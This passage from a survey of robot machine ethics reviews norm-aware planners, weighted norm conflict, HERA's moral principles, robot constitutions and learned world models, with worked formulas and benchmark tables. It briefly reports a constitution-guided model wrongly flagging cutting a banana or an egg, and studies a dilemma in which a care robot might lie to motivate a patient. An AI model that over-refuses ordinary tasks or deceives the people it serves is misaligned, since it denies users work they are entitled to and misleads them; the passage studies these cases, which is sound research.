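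In the second case, the robot should conclude that it must try again later, also with a strength above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64, so the model fails the test. Their own formula gives an even lower result, because the conclusion depends on two successive rules, each with a certainty of 0.8. The first rule gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second reduces this to about 0.51. Even if the robot were completely certain of the patient's condition, the result would be only 0.64, so the model would fail for every patient of this kind unless the experts changed the certainty factors or the standard.

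The check was useful because it found this problem before the robot interacted with a patient. When Dyoub and Lisi published, they had implemented only the part that estimates risk and were still working on the part that chooses an action.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions to estimate risk. If a weighted sum of the model's outputs exceeds a threshold, the robot arm moves to a safe position. The model classified about 73% of its test cases correctly and missed about a third of the unsafe ones. The weighted sum is also the kind of score that the Liverpool group had replaced to make its proofs possible.

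All of these systems judge one decision at a time. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a robot's behaviour over a whole sequence of actions by keeping a running total of how far it departs from what is acceptable. This total could reveal that a robot had slighted Oscar a little on every job, if each slight could be measured.

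## How can norms be built into a planner that looks ahead?

A planner works out a sequence of actions before the robot takes the first one. The consequence engine that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield tested on a grid compared single actions, so the robot could make a harmless first move that left it unable to rescue anyone with its second. A planner could detect this, and if its designers include norms in its search, it can also detect when a harmless first step will lead to a forbidden one.

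### Predicting without a simulator

A planner describes the world as a list of facts, called the state. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To predict what an action will do, the planner checks the action's preconditions and updates the list.

In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a robot three such actions for finding out who is in a room.

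| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make a noise | None | The robot has made a noise to get people's attention |
| Take a picture | The robot has made the noise | The robot has taken a picture |
| Report the occupants | The robot has taken a picture | The robot has reported the occupants |

The robot has to take all three actions in this order to report the occupants. The planner can find that sequence without modelling how the noise spreads or how the camera turns.

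The e-puck's simulator moved bodies through space moment by moment, so it could predict a collision nobody had listed, whereas a planner predicts only the effects somebody has written down. But each of the planner's predictions takes much less computing, so it can look further ahead.

But the written effects can be wrong. Lallement, de Silva and Alami (2014), in *HATP*, describe a planner developed at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse. One of its actions assumes that a robot can drive to any unoccupied neighbouring location, so the plan will fail if there is an obstacle on the way or the robot is too wide for the gap. Lallement et al. therefore connected HATP to a second planner that works in a detailed 3D model. Before HATP plans for the robot to hand a book to a library customer, the second planner can check whether the robot can make the necessary movements. If it can't, HATP tries something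 else. The 3D model includes the customer's body, so the second planner can also check the movements the customer would need to make.

HATP saves time by using recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. A recipe for moving a container might be to load it, drive, and unload it. The planner has fewer combinations to consider, but it can only find the best plan that its recipes allow.

### Costs for socially bad plans

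Alili, Alami and Montreuil (2009), in *A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot*, present HATP as a planner for teams of humans and robots that respects social conventions, and they demonstrate it on a robot working with a human partner. An earlier paper by Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, explains how the planner scores a plan P:

S(P) = sum of the costs of all actions in P + sum of the penalties for all social rules that P breaks

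The planner looks for a plan with a low score. It plans the human's actions as well as the robot's, and the robot then proposes the plan and waits for the human to agree. The cost of an action depends on the situation and on who does it, so a plan scores worse if it gives people jobs they dislike. The social rules penalise six kinds of fault:

- an undesirable state, such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time
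- an undesirable sequence, such as the robot putting something down and the human picking it up immediately afterwards
- a poor way of doing a task that should remain available as a last resort, such as putting an object inside a piece of furniture instead of on top of it
- an unfair division of effort
- too many points at which the human and the robot have to synchronise their actions
- a plan that is too complicated to explain when the robot proposes it

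The last three faults are in the plan as a whole. If Oscar had to clear nine tenths of the football field while Walter stood by, checking each action separately would not reveal the problem, because there is nothing wrong with Oscar picking up any particular ball.

Montreuil and colleagues tried HATP on a simulated scene in which Bob wants a drink on the sofa. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on a table. For comparison, they gave SHOP2, an established planner, the action costs but not the social penalties. In the best plan that SHOP2 found in 30 seconds, Bob helped a little with several tasks but finished none of them, and the robot put the bottle down on the sofa for him to pick up. HATP searched all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds. In its plan, Bob got the glass and the robot did almost everything needed to bring the bottle. When Bob announced this division of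 labour beforehand, HATP took 3.9 seconds.

HATP's plan sounds more pleasant for Bob, but Montreuil and colleagues themselves judged the plans, and only HATP had the rules they cared about. They were also still developing the part of HATP that evaluates plans by social rules.

A penalty makes a plan that breaks a norm less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that leaving the bottle on the sofa has action costs of 10 and handing it to Bob has action costs of 12. Leaving it on the sofa also incurs a penalty of 3 for putting a bottle there and 4 for making Bob pick it up, so that plan totals 17 and the robot hands him the bottle. If an obstacle raised the cost of the handover to 18, the robot would leave the bottle on the sofa and break both norms. This trade-off is sensible for minor norms like these, but not for a norm against hurting people.

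By 2014, HATP could also use social rules as a filter. For example, the user could limit how long a person should have to wait, and the planner would discard any plan that exceeded the limit. It checked only complete plans, so it could spend a long time on plans it then discarded. Lallement and colleagues wanted to move the filtering into the search.

Bob might also agree to the plan and then do something else. A successor, *HATP/EHDA*, treats the robot as controllable and the human as uncontrollable, and explores the human's possible decisions and reactions separately.

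### Conditions that reject a plan

Jackson and colleagues built their norms in as strict conditions. They added a planner and a place-recognition system to DIARC, the architecture another robot used to work out how to carry a knife to someone in a kitchen.

They write a norm as C ⟹ op(x), where C is a context, x is an action or state, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". For every step k of the plan, a norm of prohibition or obligation becomes a condition:

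- If x is forbidden in C: ¬(C_k ∧ x_k). At no step may the robot be in context C while x is true.
- If x is obligatory in C: ¬(C_k ∧ ¬x_k). At no step may the robot be in context C while x is false.

The planner combines these conditions with the goal and the rules for each action, and looks for a plan that satisfies them all. If there is none, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true together. The robot can use this core to identify why it has to refuse.

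The researchers tested the system on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms, in a university building. The robot recognised a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom from laser scans, which also work in poor light. In each place, it received the command to report the occupants. Its one norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom.

In the other three places, the planner planned, as expected, to make a noise, take a picture and report. In the washroom, it found no plan and returned a core showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. DIARC's older check covered only an action and its immediate effects, so it would have let the robot make the noise and discover the problem one step later.

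The test was small. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers played back laser data they had recorded earlier, and the robot didn't carry out any of the plans. It also didn't refuse aloud, because they left turning the core into polite speech for later work.

The way the norm is encoded could also cause trouble in a longer plan, because it prohibits any state in which the robot is in the washroom and has taken a picture. Once the robot has taken a picture, that normally stays true for the rest of the plan. A robot that photographed the lab and then had to pass through the washroom would therefore break the norm without photographing anybody there. To avoid this, the designers would need to record where the robot took each picture.

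Writing norms in terms of one robot's actions also makes it difficult to reuse them. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate the norms from the robot. They define an "institution" as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as

before((customer, pays, money), (waiter, serves, food))

A separate "grounding" specifies who and what these words refer to in a particular place. When children play football in a meadow, for example, they may use two trees as goalposts and make Tom the goalkeeper. Robots could use the same norms with real goalposts and a robot in goal. A norm that a helper must ask a worker before taking over could also apply to Walter on a football field and to a different robot in a warehouse. But Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one role, which wouldn't suit Walter if it were Oscar's assistant and also had to train a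 new colleague.

Strict conditions cause a more serious problem when norms conflict. The care robot whose patient was in pain had a duty to give medication and a duty not to give it without permission. If both were conditions on every step, any plan would violate one of them from the start, so the robot would have no acceptable plan for anything, even fetching a glass of water.

### Choosing which norm to suspend

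In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm for a while, with a penalty for doing so. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. In their example, a robot vacuums two rooms, and at each step the human who lives there has a 12.5% chance of moving to the other room.

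The robot's norms are statements in linear temporal logic. In the simplified versions below, G means "always" and U means "until".

| Norm | Statement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬humanTalking) | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | G ¬humanInjured | 40,000 |

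An earlier method looked for the behaviour most likely to satisfy every statement. But if the robot cannot satisfy them all, this probability is zero whatever it does, so the method gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead have the robot decide at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. The total violation cost is

V = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight of norm i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. The discount factor γ, set to 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less. Before the robot starts moving, the planner calculates which actions have the lowest expected cost. The robot pursues any other goals only in ways that fit this result, whereas HATP adds effort and social penalties together.

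Suppose that the robot finds a puddle that will take three steps to evaporate. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, and waiting would leave the room dirty, so the robot cannot keep both norms. Waiting costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701

Vacuuming costs at least 200, so the robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room while it waits, the robot cleans that up.

In another scenario, broken glass on the floor could injure the human and damage the robot. If the robot cannot warn the human, ignoring the glass for even one step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up costs 200, so the robot does that despite the damage to itself.

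A third scenario allows the robot to warn the human, who is on the phone. There is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on when the robot gets there. Interrupting it and then leaving the glass where it is costs

0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

The interruption seems right, but the decision to leave the glass there forever depends on the discount factor, γ. A dirty room adds a penalty of 1 per step, and with γ at 0.99, the penalties total only 100 even if the room stays dirty forever. If γ were 0.999, they would total 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the total finite, and they admit that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

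The weights can also lead to unpleasant trade-offs. A permanently dirty room carries a penalty of 100 and an injury carries a penalty of 40,000, so the robot would accept a one-off risk of injuring someone of up to 0.25% to avoid leaving the room dirty forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict order of priority as an alternative. This would remove the trade-off, but it would be as extreme as a strict ranking of Walter's three criteria.

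This method still uses arbitrary numbers, which Wilson and colleagues disliked in utility functions, but each number belongs to a norm that people can read. For example, the robot could report that it suspended its cleaning duty for three steps to avoid damage. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) adds that a robot can carry norms written in logic over to a new environment, as long as the same basic terms apply there.

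Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method only in simulation, with up to four norms. At every step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm, which makes 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for 20. The planner also needs the probability of every possible result of every action. A designer can make up these probabilities for a human wandering between two rooms, but nobody has them for Oscar's feelings.

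### Judging an action by several principles

A penalty for violating a norm doesn't show whether the robot used a harm to achieve its goal or merely accepted it as a side effect, a difference many people think matters morally. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, presents software that can distinguish the two cases. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") takes a model of an action and its consequences and tests whether the action is permissible under several ethical principles, but it doesn't search for a plan.

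In one of their dilemmas, a robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, but he isn't motivated. The robot could lie that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. The model represents the results as a chain: the lie gives Mr Smith a false belief, the belief motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

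Under the utilitarian principle, an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying has a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4 and not lying has a total utility of −5, so lying is the robot's only permissible option.

The principle of double effect has five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral. Here lying counts as neutral, because the model assigns the harm to the false belief.
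2. The robot doesn't intend any bad consequence. It intends only Mr Smith's health.
3. It intends some good consequence, which it does.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one. The lie fails this condition.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones, as they do here by 5 to 1.

To test the fourth condition, HERA removes the false belief from the model and computes what would happen. Mr Smith would not be motivated, would not exercise and would not become healthy. The false belief was therefore a means to his health, so the principle forbids the lie.

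In another dilemma, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this under double effect because he would drown with the others anyway, so throwing him into the sea is not a necessary cause of his death. Many people would still say that the crew had killed him. Lindner and colleagues chose a simple definition of causation and note that more elaborate ones exist.

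They are also unclear about whether double effect applies to doing nothing. In their summary of the results, it doesn't apply to refraining from an action, but in the text they call refraining from the lie permissible. This must be settled, because otherwise a robot could be left with no permissible action.

Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a humanoid robot called IMMANUEL, which can explain its verdicts, for instance by saying that the lie would use a bad means. They see disagreement between principles as useful information. More people are likely to accept an action if the principles agree, and the robot can pause or ask someone if they don't.

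HERA can also represent uncertainty about what people value. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot must choose between baking a cake and killing three people, without knowing whether cakes or deaths are good. After it sees somebody praise a cake, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80% under double effect but stays at 50% under the utilitarian principle, because killing might still be better. The utilitarian figure rises to 80% only when the robot also sees somebody condemn a death.

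HERA's main limitation is that engineers have to write the model of each situation by hand. A planner could help, because its preconditions and effects already describe which steps make others possible. The models also don't represent the people involved, so HERA cannot check whether the person harmed is also the one who benefits.

### Looking back from possible futures

The model of Mr Smith assumes the lie will work. If the lie might fail, the robot has to judge an action that could turn out well or badly. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues addressed such decisions in 2023 with a method called hypothetical retrospection. It considers each action's possible futures and compares the arguments that someone looking back from them could give for and against the choice.

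In the toxic spill example, stopping to ask Oscar gave the chemical a 30% chance of reaching the drain, while acting at once annoyed him only slightly.

Acting at once is easier for Walter to defend than asking Oscar first. If Walter asks and the chemical escapes, one can strongly object that Walter took a large risk with the river to spare Oscar a small annoyance. If Walter acts at once, Oscar can complain that he wasn't asked, but Walter can answer that asking would have created that risk.

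The argument against asking holds even in the future where Walter asked and nothing leaked, because Walter still took the risk and was lucky. Looking back in this way keeps good or bad luck from changing whether a decision is judged careful or reckless.

An argument can also appeal to a duty, such as the duty to respect Oscar's share of the work, so norms and predicted outcomes can both count. But the designer still has to decide which arguments are stronger. Walter's case is easy because the harms are so unequal. If the choice were between Oscar's pride and a short wait for the other team, each side could have a reasonable complaint, and comparing them would have the same problem as the weights.

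### Compared with a separate ethical layer

A planner with norms can prevent problems that a layer checking one action at a time would detect too late. It can also evaluate properties of a whole plan, such as whether it divides work fairly. It can combine any actions in its description, whereas the NAO's ethical layer used a special method that only generated ways to block someone's path.

But planning can be slow. The NAO updated its decision about once a second, while HATP took 16.5 seconds to work out how to bring Bob a drink. A plan can also become unacceptable after the planner has approved it, for example if someone walks into the picture the robot is about to take. The robot then has to notice the change and plan again. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid some of this delay by calculating beforehand what to do in every state, but that only works if the model includes what actually happens.

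A separate layer is also easier to inspect, because engineers can check it by itself. In a planner, the norms may be easy to read, but whether they work depends on the descriptions of all the actions. If nobody recorded that a robot's video call also sends pictures, a norm against taking pictures in the washroom wouldn't stop the robot from making a call there.

A robot could have both a planner that uses norms to choose the sequence of actions and a small separate layer that simulates each action just before the robot carries it out. The layer could catch some physical dangers missing from the planner's description, such as a person who has just stepped into the robot's path. It wouldn't catch the privacy problem with the video call, because a simulator of moving bodies doesn't represent privacy either.

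## Can rules written in ordinary language and learned world models play the two parts?

The hybrids described so far depend on people to describe the world in a form the robot can use. For example, people wrote the ban on photographs in a washroom as a logical condition and listed what taking a picture changes. Two kinds of machine-learning model could take over much of this work.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and a vision-language model also takes images as input. Given a photo of a kitchen, the rule "don't leave a lit stove unattended" and a proposed instruction, a vision-language model can check whether the instruction breaks the rule without anyone first translating the rule into logic.

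*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines a world model as one that predicts what a robot will observe, or what state its surroundings will be in, after a candidate action. This definition also covers the e-puck's simulator and a planner's list of effects. Newer world models, unlike these, learn from recordings. After training on enough video of robots at work, such a model can predict the next camera images without anyone describing cups or doors to it.

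The change also has a practical reason. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A list of impermissible actions is hard to apply to the network's output, which is a stream of arm positions. The norms have to apply either to the instruction or to the predicted result of the movements.

### Robot constitutions

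Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 thought they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. With a language model, a designer can simply put the laws at the start of the prompt, the text the model receives. The group, at Google DeepMind, calls a list of such rules a constitution. They generated constitutions in four steps:

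1. They took an ordinary picture of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
3. The vision-language model invented several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
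4. It wrote rules against the undesirable instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing a dining table.

This produces thousands of rules, many of them redundant. The most successful way of merging them is to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it isn't already covered and creates no ethical conflict. A language model can then amend each rule by inventing a situation in which it fails, rewriting it to handle that situation, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law refers to minimising harm.

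Amending could give Walter an exception for chemical spills in advance, but it only finds the exceptions that the language model thinks of.

### How well do models apply written rules?

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on a benchmark called ASIMOV. Its questions come from the altered pictures, from hospital reports of injuries, and from dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A model's score is how often it agrees with those people.

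The best constitution scored 84.3%, averaged over two tests. In the first, the model applied the rules normally. In the second, it was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, which shows how much guidance the text itself provides when the model's common sense is no help.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
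|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| A two-line "Good Person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, the winning constitution beat having no rules by only about four points. Even that comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The two-line constitution did slightly better than the 300,000-character one. So for a model that already has decent judgment, a short reminder seems to help as much as a very long rulebook, which is also slow to process and hard to review.

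Amending rules doesn't always help. Five rounds of amendment raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse.

Some old problems with rules also came back. In a live video demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its constitution required care with fragile items, and flagged cutting an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. SONAR, which used a language model for conversation but kept its norms in hand-written rules, had similar trouble. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution only works alongside common sense.

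### Recognising danger and predicting it

A constitution check of this kind applies to the instruction, not to the movement that carries it out. "Put the cup on the counter" breaks no rule, but the arm may still knock over a vase on the way. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check what the main controller sends to the robot's body, much like the ethical layer on the NAO.

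Without a separate simulator, the language model also has to do the predicting, and it seems worse at this than at recognising danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the benchmark, and uses it to test the leading models of September 2025. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury, then say whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

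GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The top scores were 74% for judging the effect of an action and 66% for judging how bad the injury would be afterwards. The models did worse with video than with text. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40% and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27%.

The models had the most trouble with rules about the robot's own body. Each model received a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues broke down two models' mistakes by type and found that rules about the shape and type of gripper caused the most errors. After training on just 200 examples with worked reasoning, a Gemini robotics model had a lower violation rate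 than any of the others, so part of the problem may be too little training on this kind of task.

Newer models may well do better. Language models have also started to control robot arms directly. *LEASH* (2026) reports that the software for this either has no safety checks or checks only workspace limits, step size, or collisions, so it doesn't check whether the robot follows social norms.

### Learned simulation before deployment

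The clearest evidence about learned world models comes from using them to test robots before deployment. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. Given the current images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and a list of upcoming arm positions, the model predicted what the cameras would show next. The robot's policy used these predicted images as if they were real to choose its next movements, and the model then predicted the results of those movements.

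The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of the policy did five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. People watched each eight-second simulated episode and marked it a success or a failure.

The simulator ranked the versions accurately, though its success rates were too low across the board. To measure mistakes in ranking, the team used this formula, where Rᵢ is the real success rate of version i and there are n versions:

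ranking error = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0]

Suppose two versions really succeed 70% and 60% of the time. If the simulator ranks them correctly, the error is 0, even if it predicts 40% and 30%. If it reverses their order, the error is 0.10.

The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best version of the policy, the error in ranking these changes by difficulty was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though that is based on only a few data points. The simulator was less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because all the versions did badly on them.

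Correct rankings are enough to choose the better of two policies, but applying a norm that limits the chance of an accident to 1% requires an accurate estimate of that chance.

The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Simulation is useful here because it can reveal problems like the first without risking injury to a person.

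But the predictions can go wrong in ways that a physics simulator's wouldn't. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was difficult to predict, and keeping the four views consistent for a minute or more was still unsolved. An eight-second video is also far too short to show how Oscar's trust in Walter develops over many jobs.

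A designer can also use learned simulation to train a policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a video world model that predicts progress and the risk of collision, so the policy can learn from imagined scenes to avoid collisions. The computing happens in advance, as it does when a robot simulates overnight and stores the best norm. But here the result is a change to millions of numbers in a network, which Oscar couldn't read or approve.

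### Learned simulation while choosing an action

Other robots run a world model at the moment of decision. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) presents a method called FOREWARN in which a world model predicts the outcomes of several plans and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits what the user wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) builds on the same approach, which works like this:

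1. The policy proposes several short sequences of movements.
2. The world model predicts what the cameras would see after each. The policy can continue from the last predicted image, which extends the prediction further ahead.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted future in words.
4. A vision-language model compares the descriptions and chooses one.

This is almost a hybrid in which norms judge simulated outcomes, but the last step tests whether an outcome fits the user's intention, not whether it is permissible. A designer could add a constitution to that step. The model might then reject a future it had described as "the robot reaches across Oscar and takes the ball from in front of him". But its verdict would depend on the description, and it could not apply a rule about Oscar if the description left him out.

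*Grounded World Model* (2026) avoids the descriptions. It scores each action by how closely the predicted video matches a written instruction, using a model that has learned to match videos with text. This suits a goal such as "put the cup on the shelf". It seems less suited to a prohibition with exceptions, since a similarity score doesn't show which exception applied.

Wrong predictions matter more here than in testing, because the robot acts on them at once. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) compares predicted and real outcomes and finds that they often differ in ways that decide whether the task succeeds, such as a failed grasp, a blocked movement or a misplaced object. Researchers also disagree about whether the robot always needs to predict the future. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) cites evidence that much of the benefit of predicting video comes during training, and proposes that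 a robot should generate predictions only when it needs them. Deciding when predictions are needed raises the same difficulty as deciding when to doubt a norm.

### Legal rules and a learned world model in one loop

As of autumn 2026, no published robot appears to combine a constitution in ordinary language with a learned world model in a single decision loop. The closest system, described in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), uses rules in formal logic. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. The centre cell was normally forbidden. A coloured sign could require the robot to take the cube to a checkpoint first, and if the robot did so without breaking the rules, the sign turned green and the centre became permitted.

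The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. The permission under a green sign overrides the ban on the centre. A rule can also include a fallback duty:

keep out of the centre ⊗ leave the centre

The robot must keep out of the centre, but if the cube is already there, the robot must get it out. The planner that refused to photograph a washroom had no such fallback rule.

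At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It turns the camera image into a compact list of numbers.
2. Small programs called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from those numbers.
3. The logic program works out what these facts make forbidden, permitted or obligatory.
4. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row. For each push, the world model predicts the next list of numbers, and a probe reads where the cube would end up.
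5. The planner cuts off any push that would put the cube in a forbidden cell.
6. The robot makes the first push of the best plan it found and starts again.

Waldner and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored the law and one that added a penalty for each violation, with 400 runs each. They also scored compliance with the ban on the centre cell in two ways, because a cube can have a corner in the cell while its middle is outside.

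| Robot | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban, counting the whole cube | Obeyed the ban, counting only its middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Adds a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Cuts off forbidden pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The law clearly changed the robot's behaviour, but the robot did worse at its task. The robot also handled the exception, moving the cube into the centre on 7.4% of its opportunities when this was forbidden and 53.5% when it was permitted. In another test, the researchers changed the law partway through, which left the cube unlawfully in the centre in 152 of 400 runs. The fallback duty led the robot to remove it by the next step in 114 of those runs.

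Most of the remaining violations came from bad predictions. With perfect knowledge of the cube's position, the robot obeyed the full set of rules in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% when it relied on the world model and probes. The predicted position was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was off by at least 19, more than the width of a cell. These errors also led the robot to infer duties it didn't have. It concluded 129 times that it had to leave the centre, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't there. With a safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube, the robot obeyed the rules in 88.7% of runs.

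A harder problem is that the two ways of scoring differ by almost 30 points for the law-abiding robot, and the rule doesn't specify which is right. Writing the rule in English wouldn't help, since "keep out of the centre cell" is just as unclear about corners. A language model would have to use one interpretation, and might use a different one next time.

### Compared with the older hybrids

The main appeal of the new methods is that they can handle objects nobody prepared them for. A language model can apply a rule about hot stoves to a soft toy without a list that includes soft toys, and a video model can simulate a laptop without a hand-built model of one. But camera images don't show whether Oscar feels slighted, and to predict that, a robot may need a model of the person. In *Leveraging systems and control theory for social robotics*, Marão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2026) used equations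 to predict the beliefs, goals and emotions of ten people solving chess puzzles with a Nao robot. The robot used these predictions to choose its behaviour, within limits such as keeping the person in a positive mood. Engagement, based on how bored people said they were, was 16% higher than with a robot that had no such model. This approach is closer to what Wilson and colleagues had in mind than a video of moving objects is, but it used neither written norms nor a learned video model.

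The new methods are slower than the e-puck's, which simulated about 30 moves in half a second. The law-abiding arm spent 12.5 seconds planning each push, though each rule check took only 16.6 milliseconds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) cites 16 seconds per action for a robot that predicts compressed representations of the scene, and about four minutes for one that uses Cosmos, a family of video models from Nvidia. These robots do different jobs on different computers, but none of the learned planners would be fast enough to stop someone walking into a hole. Reading rules also takes time. In *HazardArena* (2026), a model that can stop a robot arm makes a judgement at the start of the task and then only about every 20 control steps, so the robot may be acting on a slightly outdated judgement.

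A model with a constitution can give reasons that anyone can read. It can cite the rule it applied, explain the violation and suggest a fix, such as taking the hand off the chopping board before using the knife. But its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The log of the law-abiding arm, like the NAO's ethical black box, records the rule that the robot actually applied and the facts behind each verdict. The researchers used the arm's log to tell the 68 false alarms from the real violations.

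The older hybrids are furthest ahead on proof. Model checking worked for the NAO's decision module and may also be possible for the arm's legal rules, but it is not possible for the learned world model that supplies their facts. Nor can anyone list every picture and sentence that a language model might have to judge. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

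A statistical guarantee may be more realistic. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, had a vision-language model predict events such as a fixture falling on a four-legged robot. They measured the errors in earlier predictions and used them to draw a region around each new prediction, large enough to contain the object's true position at a chosen rate. A safety filter then changed the robot's movement as little as possible while ensuring that the robot could still get out of the way. In simulation, 99.3% of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only objects' current positions. But the regions are reliable only if new situations resemble the ones used to measure the errors, and a home robot will eventually encounter some that don't.

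## Has a hybrid been shown to do better, and what new faults does it bring?

If Wilson and colleagues are right, a robot that uses both norms and simulation should serve its partner and the people around them better than a robot that uses only one. A direct test would compare three robots on the same job, one with norms, one with simulation, and one with both. None of the robot experiments discussed so far did this.

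The closest test used a simulated arm that pushed a cube under a changing law. One version planned with its world model alone, and another used the world model but blocked forbidden pushes. Blocking them made the arm obey the law far more often but finish its task less often. No version used norms without a world model, so we can't tell what simulation contributed. The task involved no people, so the test had no bearing on solidarity.

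Levine and colleagues compared three methods, but they tested them on language models answering written cases. In those tests, choosing between a rule and an imagined negotiation saved effort, though it didn't give the best answers.

Winfield's group counted rescues, Bremner and colleagues checked whether a NAO robot followed Asimov's laws in five situations, and Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad asked people whether they preferred SONAR to a plain chatbot. These are reasonable first tests of whether a design works at all, but they don't show whether Oscar would be better off with a hybrid after a month.

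### Helping unasked, helping on request and waiting

There is more evidence about the choice Walter faces on the football field. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people prepare food trays with a PR2, a robot with two arms. Each person worked with three versions of it:

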